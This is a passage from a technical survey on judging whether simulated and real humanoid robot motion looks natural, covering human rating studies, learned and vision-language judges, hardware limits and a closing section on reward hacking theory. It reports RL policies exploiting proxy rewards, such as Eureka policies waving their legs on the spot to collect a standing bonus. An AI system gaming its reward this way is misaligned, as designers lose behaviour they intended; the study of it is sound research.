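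The search over latent vectors optimises only the return, so it will move towards vectors that produce less natural motion if they score better. The regulariser is probably weakest for vectors unlike any recording. LoLA's vectors stayed closer to the starting point than ReLA's, which may make them less prone to this problem. A designer can check for it by running the discriminator on the motion before and after tuning. A clear drop in the discriminator's score would mean that some of the extra return came from moving less like a person. Penalising low discriminator scores in the return would discourage this.

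Some tasks need information that the pre-trained model never received, such as the shape of the ground ahead. *Ada-BFM* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen and adds a small trainable module that feeds in depth images. In simulation, this approach learned faster than training from scratch and retained much of the model's original range of motion. Freezing the weights makes this retention more likely, but the HetSkills results are a reason to check the motion too, because a new module trained on a task reward can push a frozen controller into conditions it was not trained on, as a badly chosen latent vector can.

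## Judging whether the motion is natural and the task is done

A designer cannot tell from the return whether a policy moves naturally, because the return depends only on what is in the reward formula. The return is also an imperfect measure of whether the policy has done the task. If a reward gives 1 for each step spent standing, a humanoid that takes three seconds to get up scores 210 out of 300, while one that leaps up in half a second scores 285, though most people would say that both had done the task.

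### Meta Motivo's rating study

Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the motion, as Hansen and colleagues had done in 2024. They used 45 reward tasks and 50 target poses. For each one, they trained three TD3 policies with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on the task's own metric. They paired a video of that policy with one of FB-CPR, the pre-trained Meta Motivo policy, which had no training on the task. Fifty raters watched each pair, with the two videos in random positions, without knowing which method was which.

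For each video, the raters said whether the humanoid had achieved its objective. The form showed them the target pose or described the reward task, such as standing with the left hand at hip height and the right hand above the head. They also chose which of the two humanoids behaved more like a person, and could answer "both" or "neither".

| | Reward tasks | Target poses |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, measured performance | Average return of 249.7 | 98% reached |
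| FB-CPR, measured performance | Average return of 151.7 | 48% reached |
| Raters found FB-CPR more human-like | 83% | 69% |
| Raters found TD3 more human-like | 4% | 6% |

The raters saw similar success rates on the reward tasks despite the gap of almost 100 points in return. The jumping task, on which TD3 scored 91 and FB-CPR scored 35, helps explain why. The policy earns this reward only while the humanoid's head is above a set height and moving upwards fast enough, so the return depends on how much of the episode the humanoid spends jumping. A viewer needs to see only one good jump to judge the task done.

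On target poses, the raters' success rates were 6% higher than the measured ones for FB-CPR and 11% lower for TD3. The strict distance threshold may explain some of the difference for FB-CPR. When the target was lying face down, FB-CPR never came within the required distance of 2, but its proximity score of 0.61 suggests that it was typically about 2.8 away, which a viewer might well accept as lying face down.

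Tirinzoni and colleagues report in their main text that raters considered TD3 more successful on these poses, but in their appendix they report the opposite, with FB-CPR ahead. If the changes of 6% and 11% are percentage points, TD3 would still lead by about 87% to 54%. The study is therefore good evidence that FB-CPR looked more natural on target poses, but not that it reached them more often.

Raters agreed even more closely on the nine tasks that combined walking forward with set arm positions. About 98% found FB-CPR more natural, although TD3 had the higher average return.

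### Rewards written the way people talk

Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested the deliberately vague rewards that include "run", which gives full reward for any speed above about 1.4 m/s. For walking with the left hand up, the reward is

r = 1 if 1 < vₓ² + vᵧ² < 1.5 and the left wrist is higher than 1.2, and r = 0 otherwise.

The humanoid has to move at 1 to 1.22 m/s, but the reward formula does not constrain its right arm, direction or gait. For standing with the right foot up, the reward is exp(−speed) if the body is nearly upright, the head is higher than 1.4 and the right ankle is higher than a threshold β. Otherwise it is zero. The researchers tried β = 0.5 and β = 1.2.

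TD3's behaviour on these rewards was completely unnatural, while FB-CPR did the tasks much as a person would. FB-CPR ran straight ahead, probably because most of the running in its motion data goes forwards. To make it run backwards, a designer would have to specify that in the reward.

The two foot-raising tasks reward an ankle height above 0.5 and above 1.2, so a policy could use the same extreme lift for both. FB-CPR lifted the foot less when the threshold was lower. This fits how it infers a task, by averaging over stored states that earn the reward, because most stored states with the ankle above 0.5 presumably have it well below 1.2.

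These results are a demonstration rather than a measurement, because Tirinzoni and colleagues present them as still frames without ratings. ASE, the earlier pre-training method, could not complete all of the tasks, so human motion data alone does not guarantee success on vague rewards.

### Natural motion that fails the task

The raters sometimes called FB-CPR human-like even on tasks they thought it had failed to complete. This is the reverse of reward hacking, and a study that measured only naturalness would not detect these failures.

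ASE made the same kind of error on a combined task that required walking with both hands at medium height. It walked naturally but held its arms high. Its return was 60, compared with 139 for FB-CPR and 178 for TD3. The low return reflects a failure that a naturalness rating would not have shown, but ranking by return also puts TD3's unnatural motion first.

### What the ratings leave open

The raters favoured FB-CPR over TD3 by 83% to 4%. Only TD3's starting poses and a penalty on large commands encouraged it to move like a person, so the result shows a large relative improvement but not how close FB-CPR comes to real human movement. Including recordings of people among the videos would have provided a fixed standard.

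*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) reports a study closer to this design. Its policies choose from a learned library of short human movements. Twenty-two evaluators ranked the methods and took a Turing-style test, in which one variant had a win rate of 43%. If the evaluators had to pick the human from a pair of clips, as is usual in such tests, a 50% win rate would mean they could not tell the policy from the human.

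Selecting the best of three TD3 seeds helps TD3 on task success but may hurt it on naturalness, because the seed with the highest return could be the one that exploited the reward most. The study is also smaller than it looks, since the 2,250 comparisons on the reward tasks came from many raters judging only 45 pairs of videos. Extra raters make the verdict on each clip more certain but don't show whether other seeds or episodes would look the same.

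The two methods also differ in much more than the regularisation towards human motion, so the ratings cannot isolate its effect. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the obvious control, a model with the same pre-training but no regulariser. It averaged a return of only 24 and could not stay standing, so we would learn little from comparing its style with FB-CPR's. A fairer test might compare several regulariser strengths, all high enough for the policy to learn the tasks.

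### Stiffness, strength and variability

Raters see only how the motion looks. *Too Stiff, Too Strong, Too Smart* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes three measures of faults that may not be visible in a video.

The first is the policy's stiffness, which affects how the character responds to a push. A designer can estimate it by nudging a joint by a small angle and dividing the change in torque by that angle. The policy has to keep running during the test, because its response also affects the stiffness. Two characters may walk identically but respond differently when bumped, with one giving way like a person and the other barely moving.

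To assess strength, Xie and colleagues compare joint torques with two baselines for human performance, which is more direct than checking whether the motion looks strenuous.

A third measure is variability. A person's strides always vary slightly, but a policy without exploration noise can repeat a stride almost perfectly in a deterministic simulator. A designer can record a hundred strides and compare the spread of stride lengths and joint angles with that in human data. Too little variation suggests that the motion is unnaturally precise. Adding random noise to the commands would increase the spread without making the motion more human, so the pattern of variation matters as well as its size.

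*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) suggests judging joint angle and speed together. For each task and joint, it defines the region of angle-speed combinations that people use, then checks whether the robot stays inside it and delivers power where people do. A knee speed that is normal in mid-swing might fall outside the region when the leg is straight. This makes "human-like" measurable, but only one joint at a time, so a policy could keep every joint within its region and still coordinate them in a way that no person would.

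### Acceleration, jerk and distance from human data

Joint acceleration is easier to measure and much more common. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) reports average joint acceleration and torque. It also measures task performance by how often the ball lands within 2.5 metres of its target and how far away it lands on average. The baselines include a policy trained without human motion data. Reporting all four measures makes it harder for a method to score well by hitting the ball accurately with a violent swing, or by barely moving the racket.

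Acceleration is a useful measure of natural motion when it is compared, joint by joint, with that of people doing the same task. Low acceleration alone doesn't make motion natural. A good tennis stroke needs high acceleration, and a humanoid that shuffles with locked arms may have lower acceleration than a person walking normally.

The frame rate must also match, because acceleration usually comes from differences between successive positions:

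q̈ₜ ≈ (qₜ₊₁ − 2qₜ + qₜ₋₁)/Δt².

If angle errors of 0.001 radians (about 0.06°) alternate in sign from frame to frame, they add an error of 3.6 rad/s² to the estimated angular acceleration at 30 frames a second and 57.6 rad/s² at 120. A comparison with motion capture may therefore mostly measure camera noise unless both motions have the same frame rate and filtering.

*DreamControl*, a method for training humanoids to handle objects with guidance from human motion, combines several measures. *DreamControl* (2025) compares its policies with a baseline trained on task rewards, using human preference, jerk and a Fréchet distance. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. The Fréchet distance compares the overall distribution of a policy's motions with that of human motions. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each set, it is

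(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Participants overwhelmingly preferred *DreamControl*'s motion on every task, and its jerk was much lower. Its Fréchet distance was also better, except on the task of picking up an object. This is probably because the people in the data picked things up at waist height, while the shorter Unitree G1 often had to reach for them at shoulder height, so the metric penalised a sensible adaptation to the robot's size.

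The baseline jumped without first bending its legs, and it also failed the task. None of the averages would show that the leg bend was missing, so a designer has to watch the clip to find out.

### Learned judges

A discriminator trained on human motion can also score a finished policy. *Latent Jacobian Steer* uses BFM-Zero's discriminator to compare two methods of steering the BFM-Zero controller towards new physical effects, such as moving objects. Neither method had optimised the discriminator's score, which is a log-ratio. Over the 65 effects that both methods completed, the median score was −0.89 for one method and −2.40 for the other. These correspond to probabilities of about 29% and 8% that the motion came from human recordings.

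Every run also stayed within the G1's joint speed limits, but the commanded torque peaked above the motor limit for every method. The typical peak was 1.3 to 2.1 times the limit, depending on the task, and this excess cannot be seen from a score based on body states.

A discriminator learns whatever separates one policy's motion from one dataset, which may not be what people notice. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a network, MotionCritic, on human choices. Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions by choosing the most natural of four clips generated from the same prompt, or by answering "all good" or "all bad". All ten agreed on 82% of the 312 questions used to check consistency, so they judged naturalness fairly consistently for these clips.

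MotionCritic gives each clip a score C. Training treats the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B as

1/(1 + exp(C_B − C_A)).

A two-point lead therefore corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. Wang and colleagues then tested how often this and other measures picked the same clip as people did, where guessing would score 50%:

| Measure | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
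| Feet passing through the floor | 54% |
| Joint distance from a reference motion | 63% |
| Acceleration | 64% |
| Jerk | 65% |
| Contact between the person and the ground | 72% |
| MotionCritic | 85% |

Agreement was still 81% on clips from a different generator. MotionCritic also worked on real recordings, which it had never seen in training. When the researchers sorted 1,190 of these recordings into five groups by score, new viewers ranked the groups in much the same order. The Fréchet distance did not match the viewers' ranking. The lowest-scoring group contained recording faults, so the network could also help clean motion data before anyone trains a policy on it.

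Jerk may still matter despite its low score. People may object strongly to jitter when it is the main fault, but two smooth clips can still differ in balance, posture and coordination.

The 85% may not carry over to policies in a physics simulator. MotionCritic's training clips came from generators that draw motion directly, with faults such as floating and sliding feet. A simulator prevents most floating, but its policies have other faults, such as a skip with correct contact forces. MotionCritic also does not explicitly check forces or anatomy. Before relying on it, a designer should collect a few hundred human comparisons of clips from their own policies and check how often MotionCritic agrees with them.

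Training on the score can also make motion match its instructions less well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a motion generator to raise the score, and after 800 steps viewers preferred the new motion in 75% of comparisons and the original in 17%. The accuracy with which the clips matched the requested action was 98% before fine-tuning and still 98% at 600 steps, but fell to 88% by 800. The team advises using MotionCritic either as a training signal or as an evaluation measure, but not both at once.

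### PhySA and vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks like a convenient substitute for human raters. It needs no motion dataset and can score thousands of clips. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether its scores could help train a humanoid to move more smoothly.

Fu and colleagues asked four models to score about 100 clips for aesthetics from 0 to 10. Every model tended to give higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration. The correlation was 0.82 and 0.49 for two versions of GPT-4o, 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average of 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models rate large limb movements as confident and small, smooth ones as stiff.

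The correlation may have another cause, because the clips came from only two training methods, which differed in average roughness. Anything else that made the rougher method's clips more appealing would also contribute to the correlation. The four models largely agreed on which groups of clips were better, but they agreed on individual clips no more than expected by chance.

Another test by the same group also complicates the idea that the models give jerky motion higher scores. They trained a policy to keep its torso upright and swing its arms symmetrically, without controlling roughness in the legs. Its joint acceleration was nearly five times that of the PhySA policy (1,038 against 213), but its average score was about the same (5.01 against 4.92). These scores therefore seem to be an unreliable measure of smoothness, whichever way they are biased.

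PhySA, the training method, keeps the aesthetic score separate from the penalties for rough motion. It trains the standard MuJoCo humanoid to walk at 0.5 m/s as follows:

1. Every 200,000 steps, the program sends GPT-4o a clip of 12 frames, lasting 0.4 seconds.
2. It smooths the score over successive clips, divides by 10 and subtracts 0.5. Half of the result becomes an aesthetic reward, so a smoothed score of 6 adds 0.05 at every step until the next clip.
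3. Every 2.5 million steps, a correction module checks the training logs for stability, energy use and reward. If progress has stalled or stability has worsened, it may change the weights of the physical penalties.

Fu and colleagues found that the correction module alone lowered joint acceleration by 29.8%. When they used the aesthetic reward without the module, joint acceleration rose by 136% even though the aesthetic scores improved. This is a good reason not to use an aesthetic score in place of a smoothness penalty.

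It is weaker evidence that the policy learned to produce motion that GPT-4o scores highly. The aesthetic reward stays constant between clips, whatever the humanoid does, so it cannot directly favour one movement over another. It mainly changes how much the policy gains by staying upright longer. With the correction module present, quadrupling the aesthetic reward's strength had no measurable effect in 30 paired runs.

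In the headline comparison, which used a single training run for each method, joint acceleration was 59.5% lower and mechanical power 43% lower than with Prompt2Policy, an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model. When the comparison was repeated from scratch with three seeds, joint acceleration was only 7.2% lower, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.45).

The lower acceleration also does not show that the gait became more natural. The policy achieved it by concentrating movement in a few joints and holding the others almost still, while total torque rose by 6%. Episodes in the main run lasted only 123.5 timesteps on average, or about 1.9 seconds, so the measurements cover only the first few footsteps before the humanoid fell.

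Comparisons with three other methods were more consistent. PhySA's acceleration was 26–32% lower over three seeds, but its episodes were 37–60% shorter. Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward, had the highest return in that comparison, 879 against PhySA's 322. However, its later policies waved their legs on the spot, collected the bonus for staying up, and ended their episodes within 3 millimetres of where they started. This behaviour can't be detected from the return or the episode length.

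PhySA's improvement did not transfer to another simulator, IsaacLab, or to the Unitree G1. In IsaacLab, the reduction was 2.2%, and it was about 1% after the researchers made the smoothness term 50 to 60 times stronger. On the G1, it was 1.7% even after a search over 38 settings. None of these differences was statistically significant. The G1 initially received no bonus for standing because the code required a height of 1.1 m and the robot stands at 0.793 m.

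When Fu and colleagues retrained their policy in MuJoCo with a coarser physics step, joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, even though the policy made the same number of decisions per second. They attribute the rise to brief spikes at contact, which finer steps average out. A threshold for acceptable acceleration therefore applies only to the simulator settings used to measure it.

### Using the measures together

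A practical evaluation would include:

- the return, together with a success judgement from people who have read the task in plain words but have not seen the formula
- paired naturalness ratings, using several seeds per method and some human recordings played back on the same body
- speed, acceleration and torque for each joint, compared with people doing the same task at the same frame rate
- a learned score that played no part in training, after checking it against some of the human ratings

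When the measures disagree, the pattern suggests where to look:

| Disagreement | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High return, but people say the task failed | The reward formula does not capture the task |
| Low return, but people say the task succeeded | The policy is slow or slightly imprecise, or the formula is stricter than the task |
| Natural motion, but the task failed | The human data outweighed the task, or the policy misidentified it |
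| Low acceleration, but the motion looks unnatural | Some joints may be frozen, or the gait may be smooth but odd |
| Natural appearance, but excessive torque | The body or its controllers are too strong |
| People like the motion, but it is far from the human data | The data may show a different body or a different version of the task |
| A learned score rises in training, but human ratings do not | The policy is exploiting the score |

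## Adding the limits a physical robot needs

Shaking, stamping and straining overheat a physical robot's motors, wear out its parts and cause falls, but a simulated humanoid can do all three for millions of steps without harm. Meta Motivo has run only in simulation, so its regularisation towards human motion has never had to prevent these problems. BFM-Zero, which adapts the same training method to a real robot, gives some idea of what a designer has to add.

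### What odd motion costs on hardware

The main source of heat in a legged robot's motor grows with the square of the motor's torque, so a crouch that doubles the torque at the knee roughly quadruples this heating. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured how heat limits walking time on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. With the robot carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, a policy trained without regard to heat ran for 19 minutes before the robot shut down. A policy trained with a heat penalty kept it walking for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out.

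An ordinary squared-torque penalty is poorly suited to preventing overheating because it adds up all the joints. One joint at 20 Nm and three at zero receive the same penalty as four joints at 10 Nm (400 in both cases), but the hottest motor in the first case produces four times as much heat as each motor in the second. Penalising temperature directly is also difficult, because motors take tens of minutes to warm up and a training episode lasts seconds. An extra 10 W of heating raises a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, though it would eventually raise it by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore calculate the temperature at which each motor would settle if the current gait continued, and mainly penalise the highest. With this penalty, the policy walked on straighter legs, which need less torque.

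Heat limits can also make a robot too cautious. The policy in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept to conservative postures even when the robot's motors were cool, which made steep slopes and stairs harder.

Jitter damages a robot more slowly. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) notes that rapid changes in command can cause severe mechanical impacts and speed up wear. Motors also can't follow every command. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a workflow for training humanoid robots, lists overly aggressive policies, whose motions real motors could not reproduce, among its main failures during development.

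Contact with the ground is another source of error. A real floor pushes up on a standing robot with a force equal to its weight. Many simulators produce that force only once the feet have sunk slightly into the floor, so a simulated robot whose feet start exactly at floor level may get the wrong force, as *Contact-UAN* (2026) points out. A policy that stamps or skids presumably depends more on such details than one that puts its feet down gently.

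Any of these errors can end in a fall, which does no damage in simulation. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), one or two dynamic falls cracked an unprotected humanoid's housing, damaged its circuit boards and jammed or broke its motors. With soft protectors, the robot survived more than thirty falls.

### BFM-Zero

*BFM-Zero* uses FB-CPR, Meta Motivo's pre-training method, to control a Unitree G1 with 29 motorised joints. Its motion data come from LAFAN1, a collection of 40 recordings totalling about 2.4 hours. The recordings are first retargeted (converted to the robot's joints and proportions).

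The team made three main additions for the real robot:

| Addition | Contents | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary rewards | Penalties for reaching joint limits, changing commands abruptly, touching one body part with another, tilting the feet, rolling the ankles and sliding the feet | Hardware damage, large commands and poor footing |
| Domain randomisation | Random changes to masses (up to 5%), centre of mass (up to 2 cm), friction and joint offsets, plus pushes and sensor noise | Dependence on one exact simulation |
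| History | The last four sets of sensor readings and commands, as well as the current readings | Missing information about the robot's state |

The policy needs the history because the robot's sensors supply only 64 numbers about the body, while the simulator supplies 463. The 64 readings cover the joints' angles and velocities, the trunk's rotation and the direction of gravity, but not the robot's height or forward speed. The policy can partly infer the missing quantities from how its recent commands changed the readings. Networks used only during training, such as the discriminator, still receive the full state.

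The auxiliary rewards have their own value network, Q_R, which estimates their discounted sum. The policy is trained to maximise

F · z + 0.05 Q_D + 0.02 Q_R,

where Q_D is the value estimate based on the discriminator. The last term fills a gap in FB-CPR, whose discriminator and latent vectors take no account of the policy's commands. The penalty for abrupt commands now reaches the policy through Q_R, whatever the task.

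These changes reduced performance in simulation. The team compared the robot's model with an idealised one that always received the full state and trained without randomisation. The robot's model had a lower average return on reward tasks, 222 compared with 299 out of a possible 500, and its errors were 2.5% higher when following motions and 11% higher when holding poses. The team suspects that randomised training data make it harder to infer z from a reward. When the task was standing still, a few of the inferred vectors gave very poor results. The comparison changes the randomisation and the policy's inputs together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

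On the real G1, a single model danced, walked in various styles, held target poses, and followed rewards for moving, crouching, sitting and raising its arms. After a hard shove, it took several quick steps and settled again. After someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose. The team gave no success rates for these demonstrations, but measured how closely the robot followed six motions. The average error was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in the randomised simulation.

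The team describes this gap as only 0.0117 radians per joint, which is the difference divided by 29. But the error is the length of a vector of 29 joint errors, so dividing by √29 better estimates a typical joint's error. This gives about 12° on the robot and 9° in simulation. The gap is then about 3.6°, five times the published figure but still modest for a dancing robot.

Removing the auxiliary rewards barely changed scores in simulation, and some improved, but the real robot became highly unstable. This was partly because it used large commands that the simulator doesn't model accurately, and partly because it placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. The team reports no failure rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

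The discriminator's pull towards human motion therefore did not constrain the policy enough. Its weight was 0.05, five times the value in Meta Motivo, although other differences in scale may make the two hard to compare. *Athena-WBC* (2026) describes a similar pattern in humanoids that track recorded motions. Removing the smoothness penalties raised the success rate, but it also raised the high-frequency share of the commands from the baseline's 0.009 to 0.063.

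This makes sense because the recordings contain no motor commands, so they can't show whether a policy produces a human-looking step with gentle commands or violent ones. On hardware, only the gentle version may work. The data still seem useful for other things, as the team credits the discriminator, along with other parts of the training, for the robot's gentle recovery from a fall.

Randomisation isn't a complete safeguard either, because it covers only the errors a designer thinks to include. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a simulated test with joint stiffness that was absent from training. A policy trained with ordinary randomisation did not move forward, while one trained with varied disturbances to its joint torques reached 0.36 m/s, less than half the commanded speed.

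### Getting up without human data

In two studies from February 2025, researchers taught the G1 to get up from the floor without human recordings, so the results show what machine limits can achieve alone. The skill matters because robots fall often. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, included a fall, and that 25 of those falls required human help.

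Their method, HumanUP, first finds a way up and then makes it safe:

1. A first policy learns to get up with few penalties on speed or effort. It always starts from the same lying pose, and the robot has a simplified shape for detecting collisions. The resulting movement takes less than a second.
2. The program stretches this movement to eight seconds. A second policy learns to follow it under strong penalties, from thousands of lying poses, on varied ground and with the robot's full collision shape.

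The table compares HumanUP in simulation with its first stage alone and with the rewards from Tao's simulated get-up study. All figures are for getting up from the back.

| Training | Success | Jitter in commands | Mean power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 25% | 13.70 | 1,311 |
| Tao's rewards | 93% | 5.39 | 650 |
| Both stages | 95% | 0.56 | 92 |

The first policy's success rate is low partly because it was trained from a single pose. The policy trained with Tao's rewards shows the problem more clearly, because it nearly always got up but then kept jumping. When He and colleagues applied every constraint in a single training stage, the robot never learned to get up.

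Slowing the movement by a factor of four still required large torques and joint speeds, and training did not converge at a factor of ten. More slowing isn't always better, because it reduces only the torques needed for acceleration. At a factor of eight, those torques fall to 1/64 of their original size, but the motors still have to hold the body up against gravity, and for eight times as long.

On six real surfaces, including wet grass and snow, HumanUP got the robot up in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's own controller. A version whose second stage kept the simplified collision shape succeeded in 94% of simulated tests but failed all five trials on a real, flat floor. He et al. think this policy relied on contacts that did not occur on the real robot.

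The second study, *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, tightens the limits gradually within one training run. Its method, HoST, sets each joint's target to its current angle plus βa, where a is the policy's action, between −1 and 1. The largest torque that the policy can request in the direction of motion is then

kp β − kd q̇.

At the hip, where the stiffness is 150, β = 1 lets the policy request up to 150 Nm from rest, and β = 0.25 up to 37.5 Nm. The torque falls to zero when the joint's speed reaches kp β/kd, so a smaller β also lowers the joint's top speed unless another force is driving it.

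Training starts with β = 1 and an upward pull on the trunk of 200 N, which is more than half the robot's weight. Each time the robot ends an episode with its head high enough, the program reduces the pull by 20 N and β by 0.02, until the pull is zero and β is 0.25. Without the pull, the robot learned to stand up only from a raised platform that supported its trunk.

Without the tightening limit, the robot learned to stand but hit the ground violently and bounced. Its smoothness error on flat ground was 9.52, compared with 2.90 for the full method. Fixing β at 0.25 from the start gave a similar error of 2.75, but the researchers found the motions less natural, which they attribute to restricted exploration. A robot can therefore still learn under tight limits from the start, at least when a pull helps it up.

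HoST also penalises the policy when its commands differ too much between similar states. The real robot stood up in all 20 trials with this penalty and in 11 without it. Those 11 successes included all five attempts on flat ground but none of the five on a slope, so testing only on flat ground would have missed the fault.

Neither method guarantees a human-looking result. HumanUP's robot sometimes raises its hands oddly for balance, which He and colleagues attribute to an underspecified reward. HoST has hand-written style rewards that discourage extreme hip, waist and knee angles. In simulation, removing these rewards hardly affected standing up from flat ground, but the robot failed every time it started against a wall.

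### Bodies that differ from ours

Human likeness can also be the wrong target for a robot. The manufacturer's controller for the G1 props the robot up on its hands before it squats and stands, much as a person might. This heats the arm motors considerably, because they can produce only 25 Nm, compared with 83 Nm for the leg motors. With HumanUP's policy, the robot relied more on its legs, kept its arms cooler and stood up in about six seconds instead of eleven.

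A person who falls protects the head first, even at the risk of injuring an arm. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a robot shouldn't simply copy this, because its rigid parts neither absorb the impact well nor heal, and one broken wrist can put the whole robot out of use. The study rewards the robot for reducing damage and lets it find its own way to fall. *SafeFall* (2025) uses a similar policy, which takes over only when a separate network predicts that a fall is unavoidable. The policy's reward depends on damage to the robot's components.

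A robot may be unable to perform the human motion its designer wants. Zhuang and Zhao (2025), in *Embrace Collisions*, found that many recordings became physically impossible after retargeting. In one recording of a person getting up, the rescaled body floated above the floor until it stood. They therefore reward the robot for matching the recording only at selected moments and let it choose its own motion between them. Penalties on energy, torque and acceleration still apply at every step to protect the hardware. When they summed the two kinds of reward, the robot's commands spiked at the selected moments, so they trained a separate value network for each kind.

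The same difficulty affects latent vectors. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong et al., 2026) transfers BFM-Zero's latent space from the G1 to three other humanoids. To infer a latent vector z from a reward, the method averages over states from the new robot's retargeted recordings, because the G1's states may include poses that the new robot can't reach. All 41 rewards tested transferred. The procedure took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 100 for training a new model.

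The opposite problem arises when a robot can do things that people can't. A robot whose waist turns through 180° could pick up a box in front of it and put the box down behind it without moving its feet. No recording of a person contains such a turn, so a discriminator trained on human motion would penalise it, even if it were the safest and most efficient option. If people work nearby, the designer may still prefer a human-like turn because those people can anticipate it more easily. Otherwise, it makes more sense to leave the waist out of the discriminator's input and take its limits from the motor's torque, speed and temperature ratings.

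## What the cases show about specified rewards and intended behaviour

The "run" reward gives the maximum score for any movement faster than about 1.4 m/s, although its designer wanted running. Researchers call such a reward a proxy because it stands in for a true reward, which would score exactly what the designer wants but which nobody has written down. Three papers analyse how optimising a proxy goes wrong, and together they help explain why penalties, human data and limits on the body each solve only part of the problem.

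### When a proxy can be hacked

The strictest definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, and true return of π > true return of π′.

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Suppose one humanoid jogs like a person but takes a second to get up to speed, so it scores 270 out of 300 on the "run" reward. Another slides along on its hips, if its body can do that, and gets up to speed in half a second, so it scores 285. The designer would choose the jog, so the reward is hackable. If the two had tied, this pair would not count, because the definition allows equal proxy scores for policies that differ in true return, as long as the proxy never reverses their order. But a single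 stumble by the jogger would break the tie in the slider's favour, and the pair would then count.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how much a proxy can safely leave out. The true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters less, combined, than any single thing left in. The "run" reward fails this test badly because it leaves out posture, direction and every limb.

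They also prove that, over the set of all policies, the only proxies that can't be hacked are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, or that give every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Such a policy can use a weighted coin to choose between the best policy and the worst. For any third policy, one weighting matches its true return and another matches its proxy return. If the weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy can be hacked. If the proxy can't be hacked, the two weightings must therefore be the same for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

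Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because the same result holds for any set that contains a continuous range of policies. The researchers conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or the optimisation. However, they acknowledge that the definition is very demanding, because it counts a reward as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy.

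There is good evidence that such policies exist for humanoids. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward. Two of the researchers rated 67 trained policies on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of these policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't an accident of training, the researchers scripted two more policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained ones.

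### Stronger optimisation

When a reward is misspecified, training a larger network can move behaviour further from what the designer intended. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine faulty proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. With five of the proxies, larger networks earned lower true reward, and in four cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks had a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic at full speed but prevented the stopped car from completing its journey.

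Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types, all of which appear in humanoid rewards. The "run" reward has an ontological error, because it measures speed when the designer's concept was running. Too small a penalty on commands is a misweighting. A locomotion reward that measures the head, the chest and overall speed but not the limbs has an error of scope.

In another experiment, when a policy's acceleration commands for a car were rounded less coarsely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. This gives some support to restricting the control space, though controlling a car's acceleration is very different from controlling a humanoid with 69 joint commands.

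When Tirinzoni and colleagues enlarged Meta Motivo's network, the return rose and the motion followed recordings more closely. But the regulariser was in place throughout, so the larger network was also better at imitating people, and the result does not show that a higher return alone makes motion more natural. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as automated reward design improves, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

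### Hacking relative to ordinary behaviour

Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of hacking on this observation. It argues that a designer imagines ordinary behaviour and writes a reward that works for it. A good proxy therefore correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

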